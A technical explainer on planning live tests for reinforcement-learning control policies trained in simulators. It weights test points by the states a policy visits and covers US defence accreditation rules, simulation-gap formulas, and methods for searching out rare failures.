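# Choosing live test points from the states a simulation-trained policy actually reaches

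## Background: simulation-trained policies, fixed test matrices and accreditation

A control policy is a program that maps what a system senses to its next action. Engineers train many such programs in simulators, for robots, drones and experimental fighter aircraft, and testers must then find out whether they work on the real machine. Trials on the real machine are expensive, so testers run few of them. One way to choose these trials is to record which situations the policy reaches in simulation, how often it reaches them, and how serious a failure there would be, and then to place the trials accordingly instead of following a table drawn up in advance. Most of the measured evidence for this approach comes from robotics laboratories. Armed forces have good reason to want it but have published much less evidence.

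### How a policy learns in a simulator

Many of these policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and changes so as to score higher. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how simulators differ from the world, sets out the standard vocabulary. A state is a full description of the system and its surroundings at one instant. An action is a command that the system can carry out. The transition dynamics determine which state follows from a given state and action; they come from physics in the real system and from a set of equations in a simulator. A reward is a number that the designers' formula assigns to each step, high for what they want and low for what they do not. An episode, as practitioners use the word, is one run from a starting state until the task succeeds, fails or runs out of time,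 after which the simulator resets.

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) gives a small military example. Search, an experimental test pilot in the US Air Force, built a free simulator in which a policy flies an F-16 fighter down a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide and high. Thirteen equations give the aircraft's motion, and the policy controls the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot would. The episode ends if the aircraft comes too close to a wall. The policy receives only an observation, which is a partial reading of the state. In Search's final configuration, the observation held nine distances to the walls at each of the last four time steps, and no direct reading of the aircraft's speed or attitude. Two flights could therefore produce similar observations while the aircraft was in different states, so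 a tester who wants to know how the aircraft will respond has to record the state as well as the observation.

Training starts from a policy whose actions are close to random. The simulator presents a starting state, the policy outputs an action, the equations produce the next state, the formula produces a reward, and the loop repeats to the end of the episode. A learning algorithm then shifts the policy's internal parameters so that actions which led to better scores than usual become more likely. Search used proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. The quantity to maximise is the expected return,

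J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

A trained policy does not spread itself evenly over the states it could in principle reach. The visited-state distribution gives how often a given policy, from given starting conditions, is in each state. For episodes of T steps it is

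d(s) = (1/T) Σₜ P(sₜ = s),

the chance of finding the system in state s at a step picked at random. Suppose a policy flies 1,000 simulated episodes through Search's tunnel at 300 steps each, which leaves 300,000 recorded states. Perhaps 240,000 of them have the aircraft near the centre line with its wings almost level, 3,000 have it steeply banked close to a wall, and none has it upside down. Those shares (80%, 1% and zero) belong to that policy and those starting conditions. They change if the designers retrain the policy with a heavier penalty for large stick movements, or start every episode off-centre. They also change on the real aircraft, which will not roll at exactly the simulated rate.

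Live testing is necessary because a simulator only approximates the real transition dynamics. In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues regard perfect fidelity as out of reach for realistic robots. One of their examples is battery voltage, which sags under heavy load, so a real joint delivers less torque in a hard acceleration than a simulated one. Few simulators model this effect. Training can make matters worse, because a policy may earn a high return by exploiting an error in the simulator. They define the performance gap, which can only be measured with live runs, as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and its expected return on the real system.

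### The fixed test matrix

A conventional live campaign starts from the operating envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, weather, loads and opponents in which the system has to work. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) describes how testers use design of experiments to turn an envelope into a list of trials. A working group of subject experts and statisticians writes down the questions the test must answer and chooses the responses to measure, such as miss distance or detection range. It then lists the factors that might influence those responses and selects a few levels of each. Each combination of levels is a row of the fixed test matrix, and each row, with its tolerances, is a test point. Three altitudes, three airspeeds, two crosswinds and three target manoeuvres make 54 rows. Few programmes can afford to run them all with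 repeats, so designers often run a chosen subset, called a fractional factorial, and accept that they cannot tell some joint effects of the factors apart.

Testers use classical methods to deal with variation that nobody controls. They repeat runs to measure the scatter, shuffle the order so that a drift in temperature or crew skill is not mistaken for an effect, and group runs into blocks that share a nuisance condition such as the day of flying. The smaller the difference they want to detect, the more runs they need. In an example from the Department of Defense's guidebook, a new missile counts as better only if its average miss distance is at least 5 metres shorter, while individual shots scatter with a standard deviation of 10 metres. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, the textbook formula for comparing two averages gives about 64 shots of each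 missile. A factorial matrix somewhat reduces the number of runs needed, since every run contributes to the estimate for every factor.

Safety limits how freely test teams can shuffle the order of runs. Teams build up from benign points to demanding ones and take the next step only when the last one went as predicted. A common compromise is to keep the steps in order and shuffle the runs within each. A longer build-up comes before the first live run. In Air Combat Evolution, the US research programme that put learned policies in control of an F-16, teams simulated the software alone and then with the real hardware connected before anyone flew, as Search recounts.

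A fixed matrix has several merits. Two versions of a system can fly the same rows, so little of the difference in their scores comes from differences in conditions. Anyone can see which parts of the envelope the campaign covered and which it left out. A contract can list the rows, so both sides know when the contractor has finished. Because the rows are set before any results come in, nobody can drop an inconvenient condition without anyone noticing.

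All of this assumes that the testers know beforehand which conditions matter. That is often reasonable for a piloted aircraft, because experts have long experience of similar aircraft and the pilot can hold 300 knots at 10,000 feet for as long as the test point requires. It is harder to justify for a learned policy, because a row of the matrix can fix the conditions only at the start of a run, and the policy steers after that. Runs from a dozen different rows may lead to the same few states, and the policy may fail in a state that no row covers. Experts also cannot predict this by reading the trained program. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists opaque software and AI components among the difficulties of the field, which lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

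Conventional practice makes some use of simulation in choosing live test points. The Department of Defense's modelling guidebook recommends fitting a metamodel, or surrogate model, which is a statistical model that predicts the simulator's output at inputs nobody has simulated. Inputs that strongly change the output should then get more live data than inputs that barely matter, which moves the test plan some way from an even grid. But an input can strongly change the output even if the policy rarely encounters it. The metamodel covers whatever range of inputs the experts chose, and it need not contain any information about which states the policy visits often.

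### Verification, validation and accreditation

When simulated results will be used in place of live ones, defence practice requires verification, validation and accreditation of the simulator. Verification checks that the programmers built the model they intended. Validation checks that the model represents the real system accurately enough. Accreditation is an authority's official decision that the model is acceptable for a stated use. A flight simulator may solve its equations correctly and still fail validation because its drag figures are wrong, and an authority may accept a simulator for cruise but refuse it for spins. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, a model already accredited for another application must go through the process again before operational testing, though the earlier paperwork can shorten it.

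Whether a model is good enough depends on its intended use. In the guidebook, intended use includes the outputs that evaluators will rely on, the range of inputs, the overlap between that range and the conditions with live data, and the largest acceptable disagreement between the model and its referent. The referent is what the model is compared against. Live data from the system itself carry more authority as a referent than other models or expert judgement. The Department of Defense advises against validating on overall mission success, because estimates of it from a modest number of live trials are too uncertain. It prefers narrower measures that drive success, such as the range at which a threat detects an aircraft.

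Analysts generally compare live and simulated results with a hypothesis test, in which they assume that the two do not differ and check whether the data contradict this. When live runs are few, say ten, the test is likely to detect only a gross error in the simulator, and a finding of "no significant difference" may reflect the small sample more than the quality of the model. The guidebook recommends deciding in advance what difference would matter in practice, then planning enough runs to give the test high power to detect it. This requires a calculation like the one for the missile.

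### The US rules in 2026

The Department of Defense's general policy on models, Instruction 5000.61, leaves the rules for operational and live-fire testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office. Operational testing checks whether a system works under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing measures how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. Two of the office's manuals on these subjects took effect on 9 December 2024. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers the verification, validation and accreditation of models, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers the testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

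Both were still in effect in mid-2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), showed them in July with their original date and no amendment. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry dates from April 2026, shows no replacement for the policy above them, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024).

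*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office that wrote these rules, which the Pentagon was cutting to save money, had pulled all public reports from its website. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, that workforce reductions had let weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The cuts matter because the rules depend on the office's staff to review validation plans for the programmes under its oversight, analyse the results independently and decide on waivers. Outsiders can also now see much less of how programmes apply the rules.

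Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 ties accreditation strictly to intended use. The accrediting body must set its acceptance criteria, including the tolerable uncertainty, at the start of the process. It may not accredit a model until validation is complete for the intended evaluation "in the intended domain or region of the operational envelope". Because a model can be valid under some conditions and not others, the validation plan must name the factors that testers will vary both live and in simulation, and describe the influential conditions they will not vary.

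The same manual requires live and simulated trials to match in their conditions, "spanning as much of the operational space as possible", and testers must justify the number of trials in advance with a calculation such as a power analysis. They may not validate a model on data that they used to fit it. They should collect live data in a way that keeps extrapolation small, and they must state how much of the envelope the data will cover and what other evidence will support the rest. Where no live data exist, they must discuss the model's results as limited, and the lack of data may prevent accreditation for that part of the envelope. As worded, these rules apply to simulations whose results replace required live data in an official evaluation, so they do not cover a simulator used only to train the policy, even if its errors affected the policy.

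The Department of Defense explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI from Manual 5000.101, where rules on learned policies would naturally belong, until test procedures for them mature. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. For systems within its scope, testers must define the operational space and gather evidence on performance across all of it. Suggested measures of adequacy include how closely the test data resemble the real operating environment. Any simulation that supplements live data must satisfy Manual 5000.102. Manual 5000.101 also allows data from the training phase to inform the scope of operational testing. A tester could take that as permission to consider the states a policy visited in simulation when planning tests, but the provision does not apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

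Neither manual asks for validation at the states a policy visits, although those are the states where simulator error does harm. Both define coverage by the operational space, but they do not forbid choosing test points from visited states. Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 requires "a method for strategically varying the factors", and a rule that draws test points from the visited-state distribution would seem to qualify. A programme might also define its region of the envelope as the states its policy reaches, but it would then have to make its own arrangements for retraining. The manual does not treat a new version of a policy as a new intended use, so a simulator could keep its accreditation while the policy moved into states where nobody had compared the simulator with reality.

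### Tens of live runs, millions of simulated ones

Under the rules, tests should cover a wide range of conditions, which is hard to do with live runs. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, as Aljalbout and colleagues describe. Even at real-time speed, 4,000 copies complete 240,000 one-minute episodes an hour, and a million in a little over four hours. According to Search, the live flights in Air Combat Evolution required months of detailed planning and coordination among dozens of organisations, as well as millions of dollars in flight time. They all used one specially modified F-16, the X-62A. Ground robots cost far less to run, but somebody still has to reset the scene after each trial and repair what breaks, and live campaigns tend to have only tens of runs. Thirty live runs would not cover even the 54 rows of the small matrix above once each, so the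 tester needs another basis for deciding which conditions to leave out.

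## Why simulator error matters most where the policy goes

An exact formula for the difference between a policy's real and simulated returns provides that basis. The difference is an average of the simulator's one-step errors over the states that the policy visits, so errors in states it never reaches have no effect on it. The other errors count in proportion to how often they occur under the policy and how much they change what happens next.

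### Deriving the formula

Take one policy, one set of starting conditions and one reward formula, and let only the transition dynamics differ between the simulator and the real system. Write J_sim and J_real for the policy's expected returns in the two. The value of a state, V_sim(s), is the return the policy can expect from state s onward in the simulator. In Search's tunnel, a state on the centre line has a high value, and a state half a second from hitting a wall has a low one. For a state s and an action a, define the value-weighted error as

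g(s, a) = E_real[V_sim(s′)] − E_sim[V_sim(s′)],

where the next state s′ comes from the real system in one term and from the simulator in the other. The error is zero when the simulator predicts the next state correctly, and also when it predicts a wrong state that is worth just as much.

Now imagine a run that starts on the real system and switches to the simulator after k steps, and let Wₖ be its expected return. With k = 0 the whole run is simulated, so W₀ = J_sim. As k grows, Wₖ approaches J_real, because discounting shrinks the part that remains simulated. A run that switches after k steps and a run that switches after k + 1 steps have the same history up to state sₖ, take the same action there and earn the same reward. Then one gets its next state from the simulator and the other from the real system, and both continue in the simulator. Their expected returns therefore differ by

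Wₖ₊₁ − Wₖ = γᵏ⁺¹ E[g(sₖ, aₖ)],

where sₖ and aₖ come from a real run. Adding these differences for every k cancels the intermediate terms and leaves

J_real − J_sim = γ/(1 − γ) × the average of g(s, a) over real visits.

The average uses a discounted version of the visited-state distribution, d_real(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), in which early steps count more than late ones. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018) proves the result as a "telescoping lemma", and *MoMA* (2024) gives it for infinite sets of states and actions. The state must include every input to the policy. Search's policy uses readings from the last four time steps, so its state includes those readings.

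The same argument works in the other direction. If the imaginary run starts in the simulator and switches to the real system, the result is

J_real − J_sim = γ/(1 − γ) × the average over simulated visits of E_real[V_real(s′)] − E_sim[V_real(s′)],

where V_real(s) is the return the policy can expect from s onward on the real system. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, a method for learning policies from a fixed set of recorded data, built on this mirror form. (Their factor is γ instead of γ/(1 − γ), because their visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ) and not to 1.)

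Both forms are exact, but they need different information. For the simulated-visits form, a tester can list the states before any live test with almost no effort, but the values are returns on the real system that nobody has measured yet. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced them with an upper bound. For the real-visits form, the tester can compute the values as precisely as needed by resetting the simulator to a state and running the policy from there many times, but needs live runs to find out which states to use. A tester can't calculate the gap from either form before live testing, because both contain the real next state.

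Once live runs exist, the tester can use the real-visits form to estimate the performance gap. For each recorded step, the tester sets the simulator to the same state and action, draws simulated next states, and compares their simulated values with the value of the next state that actually occurred. The discounted average of these differences, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), estimates the gap. Comparing total returns gives the gap with less work but doesn't show which states it came from.

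Before live runs exist, the tester has only simulated visits and simulated values. Combining them gives an approximation that matches neither form. It leaves out

γ/(1 − γ) × the average over simulated visits of E_real[V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)] − E_sim[V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)].

Simulator error enters this remainder twice, through the next state and through the difference between real and simulated values. The remainder is therefore small when the simulator is nearly right, and a plan based on simulated visits and values is close to the best available. The remainder may be large if the simulator is badly wrong, which is a good reason to revise the plan after the early live results.

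### Frequency and consequence as weights

If the tester divides the states into groups, the formula becomes a sum in which each group contributes γ/(1 − γ) times its share of the visits times its average value-weighted error. The share measures how often the policy reaches the group. The error reflects the consequence, because it depends on both how far off the predicted state is and how much the value changes over that distance. Suppose Search's simulator placed the aircraft a metre too far left at every step. This would hardly matter near the centre line, where the policy would steer back, but close to a wall it could determine whether the episode ended. Luo and colleagues also note that a model may need to be very accurate at critical states, while larger errors are acceptable elsewhere.

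A simulator can therefore predict poorly and still give the right return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static doesn't reproduce what a camera would record, yet it gives every policy its correct value. A simulator can also predict well and give the wrong return. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) states that when a system behaves randomly, a simulator's predictive accuracy need not correlate with the real performance of the policy trained in it.

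The training reward may be a poor measure of how much an error matters, since designers often add terms that only help learning. The formula works for any score that both environments compute in the same way, so a tester can substitute one that counts only crashes or missed targets. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) applies the formula to safety costs.

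Suppose an aircraft policy spends 90% of its real steps in level flight, 10% in hard turns and none in spins. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so returns are between 0 and 100 and the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. The simulator is too optimistic in every region, by the amounts shown.

| Region | Share of real visits | Value-weighted error | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
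| Level flight | 90% | 0.001 | 0.089 |
| Hard turns | 10% | 0.05 | 0.495 |
| Spins | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |

The simulated return is too high by 99 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.5) = 0.584. Halving the error in hard turns would remove 0.248 of that. A perfect model of level flight would remove only 0.089, although the policy spends nine tenths of its time there. Repairing the spin model would remove nothing, because the policy never spins. In a test matrix with equal numbers of points in the three regions, spins would account for 91% of the total error, so a team that repaired the largest error first would start with the spin model.

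Older results use the largest error anywhere instead of the average. In the example, that would bound the gap at 99 × 0.5 = 49.5, about 85 times its true size. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) describes how poorly the traditional bound performs over long horizons. With the same rewards and γ = 0.99, if a simulator misplaces at most 1% of the next-state probability in any state, that bound guarantees only that the gap is at most 99, on a scale that goes up to 100. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) instead uses a bound that averages the error over the states a policy visits in reality, so errors elsewhere cannot inflate it.

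Value-weighted errors can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out in an average. A simulator that is too optimistic in turns and too pessimistic in level flight may still produce the right return. A small gap in total return is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, and a tester should check the errors separately for each group of states.

### Why optimisation finds the simulator's mistakes

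So far the policy has been fixed. In practice, designers choose it because it scores well in the simulator, which makes it more likely to visit states where the simulator is wrong. Part of this effect comes from selection. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers designers who train against a random sample of simulators with different physical parameters. The winning policy owes some of its score to the luck of that sample, so on average its score is at least as high as the best score any policy could earn over all possible simulators. The designers therefore systematically overestimate how well it will do on the target system.

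Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a related problem in which engineers record how the real system behaves, fit a model to the recordings and compute a policy in the model. They call the distribution of states and actions in the recordings the exploration distribution, ν. Their mismatch coefficient for a policy π is

c(π) = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / ν(s, a) over all states and actions,

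where d_π is the policy's own discounted distribution of visits on the real system. If the recordings contain hard turns in 1% of their steps and the policy spends 10% of its time there, the coefficient is at least 10. If the policy goes somewhere with no recordings at all, it is infinite.

Their first theorem covers engineers who collect all their data once, before computing the policy. It uses costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. For the resulting policy π̂ and any other policy π′,

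J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_opt + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] × H × ε_model.

Here ε_opt is the amount by which π̂ does worse than π′ inside the model, which is small if the optimiser worked well. ε_model is the model's average prediction error on the exploration distribution, and H = γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the range of the cost at one step. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, H is 9,900, so the formula is of little use for certifying a particular system, but it shows what performance depends on. Ross and Bagnell also constructed cases in which the two sides are equal, so nobody can tighten the bound without further assumptions.

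The coefficient c(π′) is unavoidable, since no method can match a policy that spends its time where nobody has collected data. The harmful coefficient is c(π̂), because the engineers do not know π̂ when they collect the data, and optimisation tends to make c(π̂) large. In thinly recorded regions the model may be wrong in either direction. If it overstates the cost of a region, the optimiser avoids the region, and little is lost beyond a missed opportunity. If it understates the cost, the optimiser sends the policy there. A model can therefore have a low average error on its recordings and still produce a policy that fails.

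Sampling all states and actions evenly limits the coefficient, but the limit grows with the number of states and actions. A fixed test matrix has the same problem when the operating envelope is large. Ross and Bagnell propose collecting data in rounds instead. In each round, they take half the new data from the exploration distribution and half from running the current policy on the real system. They then refit the model to all the data collected so far and compute a new policy. To sample the policy's visits from the discounted distribution in the formula above, they start a run, stop it with probability 1 − γ at each step and keep the last transition.

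For this procedure the guarantee becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_opt + c(π′) × H × (ε_class + ε_regret),

where π̂ is now the best policy from any round and ε_opt is an average over the rounds. The coefficient c(π̂) has disappeared. The term ε_class is the error of the best available model on all the collected data, and ε_regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue, provided the fitting method does nearly as well over time as the best single model would have done. If the final policies are still poor compared with a well-explored alternative, and the optimiser has worked well, the engineers know that no model of the kind they chose fits the data. They then need a different kind of model, and more data of the same sort will not help.

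Every round has to include the exploration half. If it became a small part of the data, it could have too little effect on the fit, and the resulting model might suit only the current policy. The engineers might then never discover that a better policy exists.

### The helicopter experiment

Ross and Bagnell tested the procedure on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The simulator stood in for the real machine, and the methods learned simpler, linear models of it. In one task, the helicopter had to hover in strong random disturbances, with either no control delay or a one-step delay. In the other, a "nose-in funnel", it had to circle a vertical axis four times with its nose pointing inwards.

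The experiments compared three exploration distributions: random states and actions close to the desired path, flights by an expert controller, and expert flights with extra noise in the controls. Each distribution was used with both the iterative method and a batch method that took all its data from exploration. The experiments also included an earlier iterative method by Abbeel and Ng, which uses the expert only in the first round. For hovering, every method received 100 transitions per round, over 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. For the funnel, every method received 500 transitions per round over 100 rounds. Every experiment was repeated 20 times with different random seeds.

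The iterative method performed better than the batch method in all three tasks with every exploration distribution. In each hovering task, the batch method did well with only one of the three distributions, and one could not always tell beforehand which it would be. The iterative method eventually did well with all three. It even hovered better than the expert controller, whose model was accurate only near a perfect hover, because disturbances kept pushing the helicopter away from that state. The Abbeel and Ng method improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of exploration data after the first round.

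The 5,000 transitions used for the simpler hovering task equal about a dozen of the test flights, which each lasted 20 seconds and contained 400 steps, so collecting that much data could be within reach of live testing. But neighbouring steps in a flight resemble each other, and the theory assumes one transition from each run, so a dozen real flights would provide less information than 5,000 transitions from separate runs. The experiment is good evidence that data from the states a policy visits improve a model that cannot be accurate everywhere. It involved no real helicopter, so it did not test how well the procedure copes with sensor faults, wear or unrecorded wind.

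Dann and colleagues recently extended the idea from one policy to all the policies of interest, using a coverage constant in place of the mismatch coefficient. They collected data with a policy whose reward was the model's one-step error, so it was drawn to states where the model was wrong. In five simulated control tasks, their starting data contained too few of the difficult states, such as ground contact or joint limits. Their method reduced prediction error in those states by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary fitting to the starting data. Some of this improvement may come from the extra data, which the ordinary model did not receive. The pendulum result is the most informative, since the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in the difficult states fell from 0.178 to 0.081.

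In a second experiment, both methods could collect a million steps. The baseline collected its steps with a reward-seeking policy and fitted its model in the ordinary way. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each learned model and ran them in the original environment, which was again a physics simulator. Policies trained in their models came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline models failed in three. The models differed in both their data and how they were fitted, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The result is still a warning for live testing, because a million steps from a reward-seeking policy did not produce a model that was safe for training the next policy.

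### Where the formula stops helping

The formula describes one policy. If designers retrain the policy, for instance after calibrating the simulator, both the visits and the values change. Suppose that in the three-region example the new policy moves 1% of its time from level flight to spins and the errors stay the same. The gap rises from 0.584 to 1.078, and almost all of the increase comes from the spin model, which had not mattered before. Live data from the old policy would give little warning of this, because a simulator can match one policy's runs and still be wrong about states that policy rarely or never visits.

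It also assumes the same starting conditions in both environments. Tangri and Calliess add a term for the case where they differ, which multiplies the difference in each starting state's probability by that state's real value. On a scale of 0 to 100, moving 1% of the starts can change the return by up to 1 point, more than the whole gap in the example. A test team that simulates launches in calm air and flies them in gusts may therefore see a gap even if the simulator's dynamics are correct.

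The hardest limitation is that simulated visits can differ most from real ones where the simulator is worst. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) studies simulated conversations, but its argument for how this difference grows is general. At each step, the mismatch between real and simulated visits is at most the previous mismatch plus the simulator's new error on real states. If the simulator misplaces 0.05% of the probability at every step, up to 15% may lie on different states after 300 steps. A single large error can have the same effect at once, as when a simulated robot slides along a wall that would stop a real one.

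Simulated visits are still a reasonable place to begin. If real runs start in the same states as simulated ones, any real run that leaves the set of simulated states must do so from a state in that set. A live test at that state can reveal the error that lets the run leave, even though the simulator doesn't show what happens next. But the policy may visit that state only once in thousands of simulated episodes, so a tester who keeps only the most common states is likely to miss it.

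## Recording the states and dividing the live runs among them

Planning live tests starts with recording the states the policy reaches in simulation, including those it rarely reaches. In an invented example, an uncrewed aircraft has one minute to follow a moving vehicle with its camera. A run succeeds if the vehicle is in view at the end and the aircraft has stayed within its safety limits. The team can make at most 40 live runs.

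### Logging the simulated runs

The team first freezes the policy, because the state frequencies it measures will describe only that version. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends running the real system's exact software in the simulator where practical. A rewritten copy might respond a few hundredths of a second sooner and so visit slightly different states.

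Next, the team fixes the starting conditions and the behaviour of everything else that moves. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses a software engineering term for this, the operational profile, which is a probability distribution over a system's inputs that gives their expected frequencies in use. For the aircraft, it would cover the altitude, the wind, the starting distance to the vehicle, and how often the driver tries to escape. The profile and the policy together determine the visited-state distribution.

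Starting conditions can affect the results more than anything else in the simulation. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180° and drives off forwards. The controller succeeded 90.11% of the time in the conditions it was developed in, but passed only 16.9% of trials across 1,152 simulated combinations of weather, initial state and controller settings. No trial passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene, probably because the suspension was still settling. With waits of 2.5 seconds or more, between 17.0% and 27.1% passed. The grid gave every combination the same weight, however often it would occur, so the 16.9% does not predict performance on the road.

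Testers also need to define success before logging starts. One of twelve settings had the highest J-turn success rate, 54.2%, on the simulator's built-in score. Under the stricter test Chandra Shekar and colleagues applied, no trial at that setting completed the turn while the controller was active. The car stopped short and coasted the rest of the way.

During each run, the team logs the full state at every time step, along with the policy's observation, its action and the random seed. For the aircraft, the state includes position, speed, attitude, wind, battery charge and the vehicle's motion. At 50 steps a second and 50 numbers a step, 10,000 one-minute runs take up about 6 gigabytes, so there is little reason to log less. With a full log, the team can later restart the simulator from any recorded state, or regroup the states without rerunning the simulations.

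If the policy has memory, the log has to include it, whether it is a few past readings, as in Search's tunnel policy, or an internal summary of everything sensed so far. Two aircraft with the same position and speed may act differently if one lost sight of the vehicle a second ago. The team can log the internal summary itself or a readable substitute, such as the number of seconds since the vehicle was last in the camera's view.

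The number of simulated runs needed depends on the rarest group of states the team wants to see. If the policy enters a group in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing the group at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance takes 299 runs for p = 0.01 and about 30,000 for p = 0.0001. One sighting shows that the group exists but gives almost no information about how the policy performs there. With 10,000 runs, the 1% group appears about 100 times, enough to estimate the policy's simulated success rate there with a standard error of about 0.05.

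### Forming state groups

The Department of Defense estimates that the conditions an autonomous system might meet could easily run to billions or trillions of combinations. Forty live runs can support perhaps five groups, so the team has to choose a few variables that separate easy states from hard ones. For the aircraft, it might choose bank angle, airspeed relative to the stall, vertical load, and time since the last sight of the vehicle. These give five groups, in rising order of demand:

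- level pursuit;
- hard turns, with more than 45° of bank;
- near stall, with the airspeed within 10% of the speed at which the wing stops producing enough lift;
- negative-g descent, in which the aircraft pushes its nose down so sharply that the load on the airframe reverses and fuel may flow away from the pump;
- target lost, with the vehicle out of view for more than two seconds.

Most runs pass through several groups. The team assigns each run to the most demanding group it enters, so a run with 58 seconds of level pursuit and two seconds near the stall counts as a near-stall run. The groups' shares of runs then add up to 1. The formula for the performance gap uses shares of steps, which can be very different. A group that the policy enters in 1% of runs, for two seconds of a 60-second run, accounts for only 0.03% of steps. Runs are the better unit for planning because the team pays for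 live testing by the run and each run has one outcome.

Thresholds like these are easy to explain and to reproduce in the air, but they can only separate behaviours that somebody thought of. Clustering can reveal behaviours that nobody listed. The common k-means method places a chosen number of centres among the logged states, assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until nothing changes. However, it can also absorb rare, dangerous states into a large neighbouring cluster, since a few hundred states hardly move a centre that averages several million. A sensible compromise is to cluster only the failed runs and then write thresholds that capture what the clusters have in common.

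Two states in the same group may not be the same physical situation. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which groups an agent's states to guide a search for faulty episodes, acknowledges this limitation. The team can check a group by splitting it in two and comparing the simulated success rates. If near-stall runs succeed 90% of the time at high altitude and 50% of the time near the ground, they belong in separate groups. Zhao and colleagues list the arbitrary division of continuous parameters as a weakness of coverage measures. Since nothing physical changes at exactly 45° of bank, for example, the team should move each threshold by about a tenth and see whether the plan changes much.

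### Searching for failures too rare to log

A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs will probably not appear in a log of 10,000. Guided search looks for rare failures by choosing the simulator's disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, instead of drawing them at random.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two search methods on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulated scene, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the car's position as the truck perceives it. The first method, adaptive stress testing, trains a second policy to cause a collision. At each step, this adversary receives a higher reward for a likely error than for an unlikely one. If the run ends without a collision, it receives a penalty that grows with the closest distance between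 the vehicles. The second method trains a generator of error sequences by repeatedly running a batch, keeping the 30% that came closest to a collision and retraining the generator on those.

Random simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes. After 1,000 training episodes each, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 further episodes, and the generator caused nine collisions in 300. The comparison favors adaptive stress testing, because Warner and colleagues had also tuned it on 15 configurations of 300 episodes each, more than twice as many episodes as the random baseline. The generator's result is more convincing because the failures it found, though fewer, were far more probable and more varied, while adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern. Only five of the generator's nine collisions were the planner's fault, because in the other four the truck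 would have had to brake harder than it physically could.

Repeated patterns matter for live testing because 284 versions of one failure justify only one test point. Warner and colleagues reduced 300 of the adversary's error sequences to their main directions of variation, clustered them and found three distinct patterns. They could then rebuild a typical error sequence for each pattern and use it to reproduce the failure.

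A search can also miss small regions, as Chandra Shekar and colleagues found when they replayed an adaptive search on their grid of J-turn trials, whose outcomes they already knew. The search began at the extremes of each parameter and refined the boundary between passing and failing. It found 181 of the 195 passing trials after looking at 631 of the 1,152 grid points, but missed two small, isolated regions of success. A search could miss an isolated region of failures in the same way, so the team should reserve part of the search budget for random probes.

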